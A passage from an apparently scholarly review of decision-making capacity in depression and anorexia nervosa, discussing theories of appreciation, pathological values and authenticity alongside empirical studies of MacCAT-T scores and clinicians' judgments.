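A depressed patient may still care about the outcomes but weigh them differently. If depression cuts the value of recovery in the example from 10 points to 3 and changes nothing else, recovery contributes only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. This is less than the 3 points counted against treatment, so the woman refuses. She has the odds right, and her refusal follows from the values she gives the outcomes. Sullivan and Youngner described in 1994 how symptoms of depression might have this effect. Guilt can make a patient feel that she deserves to suffer, and a patient who has lost all sense of pleasure may be unable to imagine anything that would make an illness worth enduring.

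Abraham Rudnick argued in 2002 that the standard test overlooks such changes because it examines how patients use information and ignores the preferences they start from. He proposed that doctors compare a patient's preference with what she preferred when she was not depressed, rather than judge whether it is sensible. If she refused electroconvulsive therapy when well and refuses it now, her doctors should respect that. If she used to accept it, and nothing but the depression explains the change, they may treat her and ask again when she has recovered. If nobody can find out what she used to want, Rudnick would allow a trial of treatment if it seemed to be in her interests.

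Rudnick's example shows that this comparison may yield little. A 53-year-old woman had spent a year in hospital with depression. After some electroconvulsive therapy she slept better and went back to reading, but she did not care about the outcome and wanted to be left alone. She refused to continue after eight sessions, although she knew the benefits and agreed that the treatment might help. Nobody could establish what she wanted when well, because she had given her earlier consent while depressed and the other evidence conflicted. Her son persuaded her to carry on, but her doctors stopped the treatment after the twelfth session, when she had improved no further and was refusing again. Rudnick concluded that her capacity remained largely undetermined.

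The method works only if the patient has had a healthy period in which someone learned her views, or if treatment can bring one about. People with chronic depression may have neither. According to Hermann and colleagues, Rudnick accepts that these patients' changed preferences can become so much a part of them that it makes little sense to call the preferences inauthentic. Gerben Meynen, who has also written on depression and capacity, added that people who are ill often face choices they have never had to make before, so a new decision may be a reasonable response to their situation.

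Doctors also cannot assume that depression has changed a patient's preferences. Rudnick cites research in which seriously ill patients with mild to moderate depression kept the same preferences about death and treatment after their depression was successfully treated. He knew of no similar research on more severe depression.

### Expectations that evidence cannot move

Suppose the woman still values recovery at 10 points but gives it no chance, whatever her doctors tell her. Jodi Halpern, a physician and bioethicist, calls such a conviction a "concretized emotion-belief complex", in which strong emotion makes a person so certain about the future that evidence no longer affects what she expects. Halpern's patient Ms G, on whom the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins later based a case called Donna, had diabetes and had lost a leg. After her husband left her, she refused the dialysis she needed to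 survive. Halpern holds that someone in this state can appear to deliberate, but that real deliberation means thinking through alternatives and letting evidence influence the result.

Evidence does not change Mr Pike's belief either, but his doctors can check that belief against his scans. No record could prove Ms G wrong about the years ahead, and gloomy forecasts sometimes come true. So an assessor has to find out how firmly she holds her belief, perhaps by telling her how other people in her position have fared and seeing whether that affects it at all. A man who expects a fifth antidepressant to fail because four have already failed is responding to evidence, even if he is too pessimistic. The assessor can test whether a belief responds to evidence without deciding whether life on dialysis is worth living.

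Besides depression, Halpern had in mind the fear and demoralization that can follow a medical or personal disaster. These can produce the same rigid beliefs in people who meet the usual criteria for capacity. In *Beyond Cognition*, Harding, Bursztajn and colleagues use a case of pathological grief to show that cognitive and emotional problems can coexist and need separate remedies. Explaining a drug again may correct a misunderstanding, but it will not help a patient who understands the benefits and cannot believe in them.

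### When no future looks better than another

Ms G is sure her future will be terrible, but other patients seem unable to picture any future in which things are different. Meynen approached this problem through phenomenology, the philosophical study of what experience is like for the person having it, and argued that mood affects which possibilities people notice. A severely depressed woman might correctly repeat a treatment's recovery rates but be unable to imagine herself playing in the garden with her grandchildren again.

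Ratcliffe (2020), in *Psychiatric Euthanasia, Mental Capacity, and a Sense of the Possible*, explains why an assessor might not notice that feeling has distorted a patient's weighing. Unlike a sudden suicidal urge, a settled wish to die can come with good arguments. But if the patient cannot conceive of her life improving, those arguments did not lead her to the decision, because no reason for living could have counted against them. Ratcliffe discusses Aurelia Brouwers, a 29-year-old Dutch woman with several psychiatric diagnoses who died by legal assisted suicide in 2018. A supporter told the press that she had never had a moment of doubt. Ratcliffe points out that such certainty could come from considering the alternatives and finding them all worse, or from being unable to entertain any.

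In *Temporal inabilities and decision-making capacity in depression*, Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues (2013) looked for this inability by interviewing seven patients with severe depression and six with mild or moderate depression, all facing real decisions about treatment. The severe group's scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, ranged from 32 to 46, which counts as very severe. Five of the seven had psychotic symptoms, such as delusions of guilt.

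Owen and colleagues described four things that people ordinarily do when they deliberate: experience the future as open, experience their own choice as shaping it, recognize that some possible futures are better than others, and imagine those futures in some detail if the decision calls for it. They considered the first three essential to capacity. They left open whether the fourth is essential, because someone can make a decision based on a moral conviction without picturing the consequences.

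The severely depressed patients still had some sense of time. One turned down a noon appointment because thinking about it afterwards would spoil his wife's visit at two. Several said they hoped to recover but could give no details when the interviewer asked what that would look like. One patient, who expected to be dead by the end of the day, was silent for 38 seconds after being asked what should happen before then, and finally said, "I'd like to be well again." The less depressed patients could connect treatment with a changed life. One doubted that talking therapy could alter a long-standing outlook but wanted to try it to find out.

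One man, D4, said that he had no future, but also that he expected "just the same struggle to keep going". The researchers concluded that he could see time going on but could not see one future as better than another. Yet he could still compare futures when less was at stake, because he wanted the interview to end so that he could rest and have a shower. All four psychiatrists who read the transcript judged that he could decide whether to take part in the research but could not decide about his treatment.

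Thirteen people are too few to show how common this inability is, and the groups differed in more than severity. The severely depressed patients averaged 66 years old and the others 39. Psychosis or the slowed speech typical of severe depression might also explain some of the silences. Owen and colleagues give no MacCAT-T scores for these patients, so they do not show that anyone lost a sense of the future while passing the standard test.

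Patients' statements about themselves also need careful interpretation. In *The phenomenological model of depression*, Frohn and Martiny (2023) draw on interviews with 12 people with moderate or severe depression and argue that the illness affects how well people can describe their own experience. One participant, D4, said he had no future but evidently meant something less absolute.

### How depressed patients score

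Researchers who used the MacArthur tools have mostly found that depressed patients do well on them. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* brings together studies by Appelbaum, Cohen, Lapid, Vollmann and their colleagues. Most of these studies measured severity on the Hamilton scale, but Cohen's team used the Beck inventory, which patients fill in themselves. Higher scores mean worse depression on both.

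| Study | Patients | Decision | Average severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appelbaum, 1999 | 26 female outpatients | Joining research | Hamilton 18 | Understanding 23.3 out of 26, appreciation 4.9 out of 6, reasoning 6.5 out of 8 |
| Cohen, 2004 | 20 inpatients | Joining research | Beck 41 | Mostly in the highest range for all three abilities |
| Lapid, 2003 | 40 inpatients | Electroconvulsive therapy | Hamilton 30 and 31 in two groups | High overall; nobody below 2 out of 4 on appreciation |
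| Vollmann, 2003 | 35 inpatients | Treatment | Hamilton 21.8 | 2.9% to 20% impaired, depending on the cut-off |

Appelbaum's patients were only moderately depressed, and *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society’s Agent for Mental Illness Treatment* cautions that the results may not apply to severe or psychotic depression. Lapid's patients were much more ill but still scored well. The eleven with psychotic symptoms did worse on appreciation than the rest, but even they got at least half marks.

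Clinicians' own judgments vary more. The doctor in Vollmann's study found only one of the 35 patients incapable. Doctors in Bean and colleagues' study judged that 21 of 96 patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy could not consent to it. Owen's team used the MacCAT-T to guide a clinical judgment, without relying on scores alone, and found that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity. Incapacity was associated with more severely depressed mood.

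The review suggests there may be a measurement problem, because Lapid's very ill patients did so well on appreciation while doctors found a fifth of Bean's patients incapable. But the two groups may not be comparable, since Bean's papers do not report how severe the depression was. Doctors' judgments of capacity are also too unreliable to be the standard for checking a test.

More recent evidence comes from people with much milder symptoms. Santos, Amaral and Afonso (2026), in *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, tested 60 Portuguese people aged 60 or over who had no cognitive impairment. Their instrument also scores the four abilities, but its questions are about an imaginary patient with knee arthritis. Capacity scores had almost no correlation with symptoms of depression (−0.08) or anxiety (−0.01).

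After adjusting for age, education, cognition and anxiety, the researchers found that scoring ten points higher on a 30-point depression scale was associated with scoring 3.3 points lower on the capacity test. The association disappeared without the three participants who scored above 15 for depression. Santos and colleagues consider the result compatible with an effect that begins only in clinically serious depression, but three people are too few to establish one. Questions about an imaginary knee also cannot show whether participants care about their own health.

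None of these figures can settle whether the four abilities are enough, because the critics dispute the tests that produced them. In the 1999 study, Appelbaum's team tested appreciation with questions such as whether patients believed they would see their therapist as often as was best for their care. A woman who did not care about her treatment could still have got full marks.

The critics also have a problem, because they build their theories around patients they already consider incapable. It would help to know whether severely depressed patients who pass the test stand by their refusals after they recover. But a change of mind would not prove that they lacked capacity when they refused, because people can regret choices they were able to make.

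### Does appreciation already cover these cases?

Defenders of the four-abilities model can answer that many of these patients lack one of the four abilities. Under Grisso and Appelbaum's definition, people lack appreciation if an emotional state or a cognitive deficit keeps them from seeing how their illness or treatment bears on them. Under the MacCAT-T scoring rules, a patient without delusions who denies that treatment could help may still score 0 if severe depression strongly influences the denial. Some critics partly agree. Ratcliffe thinks that a patient who cannot contemplate an alternative is impaired to some degree in all four abilities, and Meynen allows that the standard approach may well cover the effects he describes.

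This reply works for a patient who is certain, against all evidence, that treatment cannot improve her life. It may also work for D4, who said that going home with support would make no difference. It does not work for the volunteer who does not mind liver damage, for Rudnick's patient, who agreed that electroconvulsive therapy might help, or for Mrs Lund, who got full marks for appreciation.

To find these patients incapable, an assessor would have to count concern about the outcome as part of appreciation. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* suggests that the concept of appreciation is broad enough to include it. But a defender who includes it has accepted Elliott's extra requirement and called it appreciation. The requirement still needs the same justification as a fifth ability would, because it would prevent the same patients from making the same decisions.

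Even where the existing definition fits, assessors get little help in applying it. The court rulings behind the concept date from a time when the right to refuse antipsychotic drugs was a major issue, and the most detailed ones concerned patients with delusions who did not recognize that they were ill. Awareness of illness has proved a good guide to capacity in schizophrenia but a poor one in depression. Grisso and Appelbaum acknowledged that they had trouble finding a way to measure appreciation in depressed patients. Two assessors could follow the scoring rules and still disagree about whether a patient's pessimism comes from depression or from a realistic view of her illness.

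### Would healthy people pass?

The other main reply repeats the objection to Buchanan and Brock's version of appreciation, that healthy people are also bad at predicting their own feelings (affective forecasting). People without a disability, for example, tend to expect life with one to be much unhappier than disabled people report. A man who refuses an amputation because of such a forecast may be making the same kind of mistake as Ms G, but he would ordinarily keep the right to decide.

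Halpern's requirement is weaker than Buchanan and Brock's, because a patient can meet it with a wrong forecast as long as evidence can still affect that forecast. If the man met people who had lost a leg and lived contentedly, he might still refuse, but he would presumably take their experience into account. Whether Halpern's test respects inclusivity depends on that assumption. Even a patient with no mental illness may be too frightened on the day of a diagnosis to respond to good news, and an assessor who saw him only then could mistake passing shock for a loss of capacity.

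Owen and colleagues require even less, since a patient can recognize that one future would be better than another while being quite wrong about how much better. Most adults can probably do this most of the time, but the interviews do not establish it. The comparison group was people with milder depression who were waiting for therapy, and it included no medical patients who had just received frightening news. If many such patients also failed to see any future as better than another, the requirement would exclude too many people.

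Indifference and changed weights can occur without poor affective forecasting. The volunteer may know exactly how liver damage would feel, and the woman who now values recovery at 3 points may predict her future feelings perfectly. Elliott and Rudnick face the difficulty that healthy people's priorities change too, sometimes just as suddenly, for example after a bereavement or a religious conversion. Emotion helps cause many of these changes, including good ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has a principled way to separate emotion's good influences on decisions from its bad ones without relying on an opinion about the choice itself.

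## Values traced to an illness

If assessors can't tell emotion's good influences from its bad ones without judging the choice itself, they could look instead at where the patient's values came from. Perhaps doctors owe respect to a patient's own values, however odd, but not to values an illness has produced. Most of the debate about this idea concerns anorexia nervosa, because some people with the illness understand what starvation is doing to them and still care more about being thin than about staying alive.

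### Why deciding takes values

Buchanan and Brock, and later Charland, argued that people can weigh treatment options only against some conception of what is good. Hermann and colleagues illustrate the point with a ten-year-old girl who meets all the cognitive standards. She can follow an explanation of her treatment and compare it with the alternatives, but she is only beginning to work out what she wants from life, so she has little to weigh them against.

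Values also need to be stable enough, according to Buchanan and Brock, for a patient to reach a decision and stick to it while doctors discuss it, begin treatment and carry it out. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) describes a man with schizophrenia who agreed to have a pacemaker fitted when a reassuring senior cardiologist spoke to him. Over the next two days he kept going back and forth, repeatedly refusing when a younger doctor tried to take him to the operating room.

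This requirement is modest. It allows any values, and they need not last a lifetime, so someone who has recently changed religion can meet it. It also doesn't explain what might be wrong with a refusal of treatment in anorexia, since people who have pursued thinness for years have more stable priorities than most of us.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease are still "valuers", meaning that some things still matter to them even though they may be too confused about the facts to decide on their own treatment. For example, a retired teacher may not be able to follow an explanation of heart surgery but may still care a great deal about being useful to other people. Doctors usually assume that once a patient can no longer make decisions, her advance instructions take over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,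 Jaworska thinks that the current values of someone like this teacher should count for more than those instructions, and that her carers should, within reason, help her pursue what she can no longer pursue alone.

Having values is therefore not enough for capacity, but a patient who lacks capacity may still have values that others should take into account. This complicates finding a patient incapable because of her values, since whoever decides for her will still have to consider those values.

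### Ten young women

In a series of articles beginning in 2003, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Ray Fitzpatrick reported on long interviews with ten young women who had anorexia. They asked the women how they understood the illness, why they wanted to lose so much weight, how they felt about treatment and what might lead them to refuse it. The women also took the MacCAT-T and filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms.

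Their MacCAT-T scores were about as good as those of healthy people. They understood the facts and reasoned well, and most clearly meant to go on losing weight. They told the interviewers that being thin mattered more than family, friends, education, work or even life, although some of these had once mattered more to them. One woman said that she didn't mind dying but didn't really want to either, and that losing weight was "the main thing". The researchers concluded that anorexia may undermine capacity in ways the usual tests miss.

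Grisso and Appelbaum disagreed in a 2006 reply, arguing that the interviews showed many of these women did have trouble with reasoning and appreciation. White (2017) quotes some of the evidence in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*. Several participants understood that anorexia can disable or kill, but one added that "part of me didn't believe it", another had thought the risk did not apply to her, and a third said, "I won't die." If they did not believe they were in danger themselves, they lacked appreciation as Grisso and Appelbaum define it, and there is no need for a new theory about values.

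The same ten women had normal scores according to one account and widespread problems with appreciation according to another. Both accounts can be true, because a woman can earn full marks for appreciation on the MacCAT-T by accepting her diagnosis and agreeing that treatment might help, and still expect to survive. A long interview is much more likely to reveal that expectation. Some of the remarks are also in the past tense, so they may describe what a woman believed when she was more ill, and someone who half believes a warning is hard to score. These difficulties may be why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that all or most of the women had capacity by the usual criteria, depending on how much weight one gives to appreciation.

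The reply probably accounts for some of the women. A patient who says she won't die is making a prediction, and if she wants to live, a false prediction will lead her to act against that wish. But for the woman who did not mind dying, correcting her beliefs about the risk would not give her a reason to eat. White concludes that failures of appreciation affect some patients with anorexia but plausibly not all.

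Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 English judgment, describes a woman whom the court called Beatrice. She was intelligent and knew without any doubt that she would die if she kept to 260 calories a day, so her appreciation was not in question. The judge nevertheless found that her anorexia made her unable to decide about food and fluids. To have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person in England or Wales must be able to understand information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Beatrice plainly understood, so the judge presumably found that she could not weigh what she knew.

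### Seventy women at a Dutch clinic

Ten interviews are too few to show how common the problem is. *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues, 2016) reports on 70 women with severe anorexia at a specialist centre in the Netherlands. Their average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was 15.5, and the healthy range begins at 18.5. Experienced psychiatrists judged that 24 of them, about a third, had diminished capacity to consent to treatment.

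| | Full capacity (46 women) | Diminished capacity (24 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Average body mass index | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Average years of illness | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Earlier treatment for an eating disorder | 65% | 91% |
| Living on welfare benefits | 11% | 53% |
| Average MacCAT-T appreciation score (0–4) | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Average severity of eating disorder symptoms (0–6) | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The women with diminished capacity were thinner and had poorer social functioning. They also did worse on tests of set-shifting, the ability to change approach when a rule or task changes, and the researchers took this as a sign of rigid thinking. Still, the psychiatrists found full capacity in 43% of the women whose body mass index was below 15.

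Symptom severity hardly differed between the women the psychiatrists found capable and those they found incapable. If the psychiatrists had been detecting an extreme attachment to thinness, one would expect the women they found incapable to have more severe symptoms. The symptom score also covers eating habits, so it isn't a pure measure of values, but it gives no support to the view that psychiatrists are less likely to think a woman capable the more she cares about thinness.

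The women whom psychiatrists judged to have diminished capacity did have worse outcomes. The team contacted all the women again after one and two years, and 50 took part the second time. By then, an estimated 54% of the women with diminished capacity had not recovered even partly, compared with 27% of the others. The average appreciation score had fallen to 2.9 in the first group and was still 3.8 in the second. However, a poor outlook is not the same as incapacity, and the study included few patients of the kind that philosophers worry about, since 92% of the women followed the treatment advice they received at the start.

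The researchers also compared the psychiatrists' judgments with the results of the MacCAT-T, this time with Thomas Grisso on the team. The totals were almost identical. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, the psychiatrists found 24 women to have diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T put 25 in that category and 43 in the other, which leaves two of the women unclassified. But Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, report a kappa of only 0.23. Kappa measures how far two methods agree beyond what chance would produce:

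kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With these totals, the two methods would agree on about 54% of the women by chance alone. A kappa of 0.23 means they agreed on about 65%, or 44 of 68. The remaining 24 women had diminished capacity by one method but not the other, and only about a dozen had it by both.

So the psychiatrists' judgments and the interview results often differed on which women had diminished capacity. The psychiatrists may have noticed a real problem that the four abilities don't cover, as Tan and her colleagues would expect, or they may have reacted to how ill a woman looked. The low kappa fits both explanations, and Elzakkers and colleagues say that more research is needed to find out why clinicians judge so many patients with anorexia to have diminished capacity.

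### The case against pathological values

Tan and her colleagues used the term "pathological values" for values that arise from a mental disorder rather than from the person who has it. They wanted to explain how a woman with anorexia who starves herself differs from a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both value something above survival, and both may reason well. Tan's group held that the Witness's values are her own, while the other woman's come from her illness. A doctor could then doubt the capacity of the woman with anorexia without judging thinness a bad thing to want, so the idea seems to respect the rule of value neutrality.

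Many clinicians already consider pathological values when they judge capacity. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) reports a survey in which doctors who treat eating disorders read a case description. In Japan 23% of them thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide, as did 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. The doctors who held this view put more weight on the patient's pathological values than the others did. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* describes a similar survey of 73 members of Japanese mental health review boards. Twenty-five thought that the patient lacked capacity, and 22 of these gave the wish to be thin or the fear of obesity as the reason. But of the 48 who thought that she had capacity, 40 still said that her refusal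 should not be respected. Whether the patient had capacity seems to have mattered less to these board members than it should under the theory of consent.

Even if anorexia has produced a value, it isn't clear why the value should make someone worse at deciding. In 2009 Whiting came close to arguing that because these values leave the four abilities intact, they are no evidence of incapacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes capacity requires nothing beyond the four, which is the point at issue. That is fair, but Tan's side still has to explain how such a value impairs decision-making, because its origin in illness isn't enough to show that it does. If a heart attack frightens a man into caring more about his children than about his career, a disease has caused his new priorities, but nobody would think him less able to decide because of it.

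One way to supply the missing step is to say that the value crowds out everything else. A heading in Hill Dickinson's summary of the Beatrice case, "There is nothing else to weigh", suggests this kind of problem. If thinness counts for so much that no other consideration could ever matter, the patient may only appear to compare her options, because the result is fixed in advance. But then the fault is in how the value affects her reasoning, not in where it came from. A healthy person with an equally overwhelming value would have the same fault, and many martyrs would count as incapable. If the source of the value matters in its own right, Tan's group needs to show that capacity requires authentic values.

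The proposal also threatens diagnostic neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if anorexia produces pathological values in every patient, and such values are enough for incapacity, then no patient with anorexia has the capacity to refuse treatment. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) accuses one court of reasoning this way. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the same complaint about capacity assessments more generally, and a further complaint that some assessors do not engage with a patient's own reasons for refusing.

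Tan's group could answer that a value is pathological only if it is extreme, such as one the patient ranks above her life. Fewer patients would then be judged to lack capacity, and a doctor would have to talk to each patient before deciding. But a soldier or a hunger striker may also rank something above life. To let them keep their right to decide, a doctor would again have to rely on the source of the value, and in practice the main evidence that a value comes from anorexia is that the patient has anorexia.

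Saying that anorexia causes the wish to be thin may not even be informative. Psychiatrists define most mental disorders by their symptoms rather than by an underlying cause, and an intense wish to be thin is one of the symptoms that define anorexia. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, the explanation amounts to saying that a strong desire for thinness causes itself. People who accept this objection can still regard anorexia as a serious illness.

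A more specific hypothesis would avoid this circularity. Starvation affects the brain, and some researchers think that being severely underweight makes people more compulsive. If starvation itself strengthened a woman's devotion to thinness, her priorities should change as she regained weight, and researchers could check whether they did. People who have recovered from anorexia do seem to view life and death differently from people who are still ill. But recovery involves much more than weight gain, and a patient whose values changed back would have been likely to recover anyway. Even a convincing result would show only that starvation had caused the value, not why that makes for a worse decision.

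### When the illness feels like part of the self

Tan's group also found that many young women saw anorexia as an essential part of who they were. Such a patient may refuse treatment because losing the illness could mean becoming someone else. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* lists this sense of identity among the obstacles to accepting treatment, together with changed values and battles with professionals over control. An assessor should therefore not assume that a refusal comes from the wish to be thin.

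If a woman says that her anorexic values are her own, a doctor who calls them foreign to her is claiming to know her better than she does. This is a serious drawback for an argument that began with respect for patients' own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who uses authenticity to explain such women's incapacity will probably have to stop treating people as the final authority on which of their values are authentic.

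White reaches much the same conclusion from the opposite starting point, favouring the use of authenticity in assessments of serious decisions. The main aim is to protect patients, since a doctor who asks what a patient has always cared about has less room to rely on personal opinions about what is reasonable. Grisso and Appelbaum suggest something similar for religious refusals, where an assessor can ask whether the belief is older than the treatment decision and whether the patient has lived by it. An objection that a patient first forms on the morning of an operation would need more explanation than a lifelong believer's. But a woman who has organized her life around not eating for 15 years easily passes both checks. White accepts that once such values have lasted long enough and fit into a coherent personality, decisions based on them are authentic. Patients who feel alienated from the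 illness, or whose wish to be thin conflicts with other lasting values, may not meet this standard.

Treatment may partly explain that difference between patients. Clinicians often teach people with anorexia to label certain thoughts as belonging to the illness, a method called externalization. It can help a woman resist those thoughts, but it also gives her a way of talking about herself. If she later tells an assessor that the anorexia is refusing and not her, she may be reporting what she feels or repeating what she has learned. A woman who has never had treatment might describe the same state of mind as simply what she wants.

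### Where beliefs and values blur

Hope and his colleagues found a more general problem when they analysed the interviews closely in 2011 and 2013. Patients described the same experience in different words at different times. This matters because a false belief about one's own condition, unlike an unusual value, can count against capacity.

They compared anorexia to an optical illusion. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a woman may have an overpowering sense that she is fat and yet know, when she reflects, that she is dangerously thin. If an interviewer asks what she believes, she will truthfully say that she is too thin. But when someone offers her a meal or a place in hospital, her sense of being fat drives her response, and the danger of starving seems faint by comparison.

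In one sense her refusal is based on a false belief, because it comes from feeling fat when she isn't. But she doesn't accept that she is fat, so in another sense it is not. An assessor who concentrates on the feeling will find that she lacks appreciation, while one who concentrates on her considered opinion will find nothing wrong.

Then her doctor asks her to justify the refusal. She knows that she is not fat, so she can hardly give that as her reason. She says instead that she would rather risk death than gain weight, because no other argument makes sense of her choice. This sounds like a statement of her values, and on the standard model she is entitled to act on it. Hope and his colleagues suspect that she may not have clearly held this preference before the conversation and may have come up with it to satisfy her doctor.

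If they are right about some patients, part of the argument over pathological values rests on a mistaken assumption. Researchers have been asking whether an illness could give a woman the view that thinness matters more than life, but she may never have held that view outside an interview. The account also explains how the decision goes wrong, which the idea of a pathological value did not. The woman acts on how things seem to her, even though she herself rejects that impression.

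The illusion does not fit every patient. Some of Tan's participants felt fat but also cared about thinness as an achievement or as part of themselves, and that concern involves no false appearance to correct. Hope and his colleagues also did not provide a way to tell which preferences a patient had made up on the spot. Healthy people also work out what they think while explaining it to a doctor, and some find a reason only after they have made a choice. An assessor could ask again on another day in different words, and might reasonably put less trust in a preference that had disappeared. But a preference that lasted through several conversations could be either a real value or an answer the patient had learned to give.

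### Scott Kim's two questions

In 2016 the psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim proposed a narrower test, the "ability to value." The name is a little misleading, since the test concerns whether a patient can apply her own values to the decision, not whether she values anything at all. An assessor first asks whether the values behind the choice are really the patient's or whether she is acting out of character. If they seem foreign to her, the assessor looks for evidence that they appeared with a mental disorder or after an event connected with one.

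The second question protects people who have changed their minds. Assessors already make a similar check for appreciation. When a patient does not believe her doctors, assessors have to find out whether the cause is something like confusion in intensive care or her religion, and only the first counts against her. Kim wanted assessors to be very careful, and he did not think that failing his test was enough to show incapacity. He was vague about how much it should contribute.

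The test works best when the change is recent and sudden. Suppose that Mr Hale, who is 58, has taken medication for depression for many years. He has a small, slow-growing kidney tumour that surgeons could remove. He passes the MacCAT-T but refuses the operation because he wants to die. His daughter and his family doctor are astonished, since he has always accepted treatment and was planning a walking holiday a month ago. He stopped taking his tablets three weeks ago and began to talk of dying soon afterwards. He is acting out of character, and the change followed an event connected with his illness, so his doctors have good reason to doubt that the refusal reflects his own values. The operation is not urgent, so they can encourage him to restart the medication and ask him again about the operation in two months.

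Even this case depends on more than dates. If Mr Hale had decided to die after some private loss and had stopped his tablets because he no longer saw the point of them, the dates would be much the same, but his wish to die would explain the missed tablets rather than result from them. An assessor therefore has to ask him why he stopped, and cannot rely on his daughter and the pharmacy's records alone.

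### Changed by illness or taught by it

There is often nothing wrong with new values after an illness, because people learn things from being ill that they could not have known before. A woman who always said that she would fight cancer to the end may refuse a second round of chemotherapy because she has now been through the first. Her friends may find this out of character, and the change did follow an illness. But she changed her mind because of what she learned from being ill, not because a disorder altered her priorities.

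She passes Kim's second question because cancer is not a mental disorder. The question is less helpful when the experience is itself the disorder. A man in his seventh episode of severe depression may refuse to have electroconvulsive therapy again because he lost months of memories the last time. His refusal is new, and it could be a result of the depression, a sensible conclusion from what happened to him, or some of both.

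An assessor can check whether the patient can connect the new value to something he went through, as this man can, and whether the value outlasts the episode. The assessor can also check whether the value would change if the facts did, for example if his doctors offered a form of the treatment that spares memory better. All of these clues can mislead. Articulate people can find a connection for almost anything, and a firm moral conviction would not change with the facts either. Waiting for the episode to end gives the best evidence, but the decision often cannot wait, and a value that disappears on recovery may have been a reasonable response to how bad things were. Rudnick's comparison of a depressed patient's preferences with her earlier ones has the same difficulty.

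Kim saw this danger, which is why he urged so much caution. But as Jennifer Hawkins objected, such a cautious test leaves many patients with the right to decide even though most people would feel they lack capacity.

### Ill since the age of thirteen

Kim's test is least helpful for the patients whose cases started the debate. Ms Dale, also invented, is 29 and has had anorexia since she was 13. She refuses hospital treatment because she would have to gain weight. An assessor would find that she isn't acting out of character, because she has wanted the same thing for 16 years. The only values she held before the illness are those of a child. At 12 she loved swimming and wanted to please her parents, but adults aren't expected to keep the values they had at that age.

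Her devotion to thinness, however, can be traced to the illness. They began together, and her parents can name the school term. But Kim requires both that the values seem foreign to the patient and that they can be traced to a disorder, and hers do not seem foreign to her. His test therefore gives no grounds for doubting her capacity, but it cannot show that she has capacity either, because it had nothing to compare her with.

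Cases like this are common. The women in the Dutch study fell ill at just under 18 on average and were 27 when they took part. Many had been ill for their whole adult lives, so an assessor would have little evidence of what they would have valued without the illness.

Suppose another woman, Ms Reed, fell ill at 35 after years as a contented cook who loved to eat. At 37 she refuses treatment with exactly the same words and state of mind as Ms Dale. Kim's test would raise doubts about Ms Reed but not about Ms Dale. This is hard to accept if capacity is an ability a person has at a particular time, because the two women are now alike. Kim could reply that a patient's history is only evidence about her present condition, and that there happens to be more evidence about Ms Reed. Because the law presumes capacity, Ms Dale keeps her right to refuse when evidence is lacking. This position is consistent,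 but it gives a patient's refusal more protection the earlier her disorder began and the longer it has lasted.

### Valuing as an ability

Kim has since worked out a different version with Harcarik and another colleague, which looks at what a person can do with a value instead of where it came from. In their view, a patient must have values that bear on the decision, have access to them, be able to reason with them about what to do, and be able to act on the result. They distinguish values from desires because someone can want a thing while thinking it unimportant, or even wishing not to want it, but to value something is to think that it matters. A patient loses the right to decide only if one of these four abilities is substantially impaired and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explains the impairment. The requirement of a dysfunction is a safeguard, and it can be met without a diagnosis.

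Mrs Lund would probably fail at the start, because she has no values that bear on whether she lives. Patients with anorexia might fail in other ways. One person Hope's team interviewed said part of her knew she needed help, while another part was screaming at her to run 600 miles in the opposite direction. Harcarik and colleagues think that such a patient has access to her values but may be unable to reason from them to a decision. They add that most people feel torn when they face a hard choice. An assessor would therefore have to find that the patient could not resolve the conflict, not just that she had one.

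This version explains how a decision goes wrong without calling any value pathological, and it protects people with strange priorities better than Tan's proposal does. Harcarik and colleagues apply it to a person with body integrity identity disorder, who feels that a healthy limb is not part of him and wants a surgeon to remove it. His wish is very unusual and comes from a disorder. But he can compare a future of constant distress with a future without the limb, decide which matters more to him, and act accordingly, so they find no impairment in his ability to value.

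By the same reasoning, Ms Dale may well have capacity. If she is not torn, knows what she is giving up, puts thinness first and acts on it, all four abilities are working. Harcarik and colleagues reject any blanket judgment about anorexia and would want to talk with her at length before reaching a view. Their account can give an answer where Kim's earlier test could not. People who were already sure that a woman like her cannot make this decision will disagree with that answer, but they will need to find a fault in how she decides, not only in what she wants. Harcarik and colleagues do find such a fault in patients who conclude that they should eat but cannot make themselves do it.

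## Values a person endorses but cannot resist

Ms Dale never concludes that she should eat, so she has no trouble acting on her conclusions. She wants to be thin and is glad that she wants it. Anyone who still doubts her capacity could argue that the wish isn't really hers, or that it is hers but has too much power over her. Philosophers who make the first argument often look at how a desire fits with the rest of a person's mind or with her life story, rather than at its psychiatric causes.

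### Three tests of whether a desire is one's own

Gough's *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2025) compares several tests of this kind and argues that they all fail for the same sort of patient.

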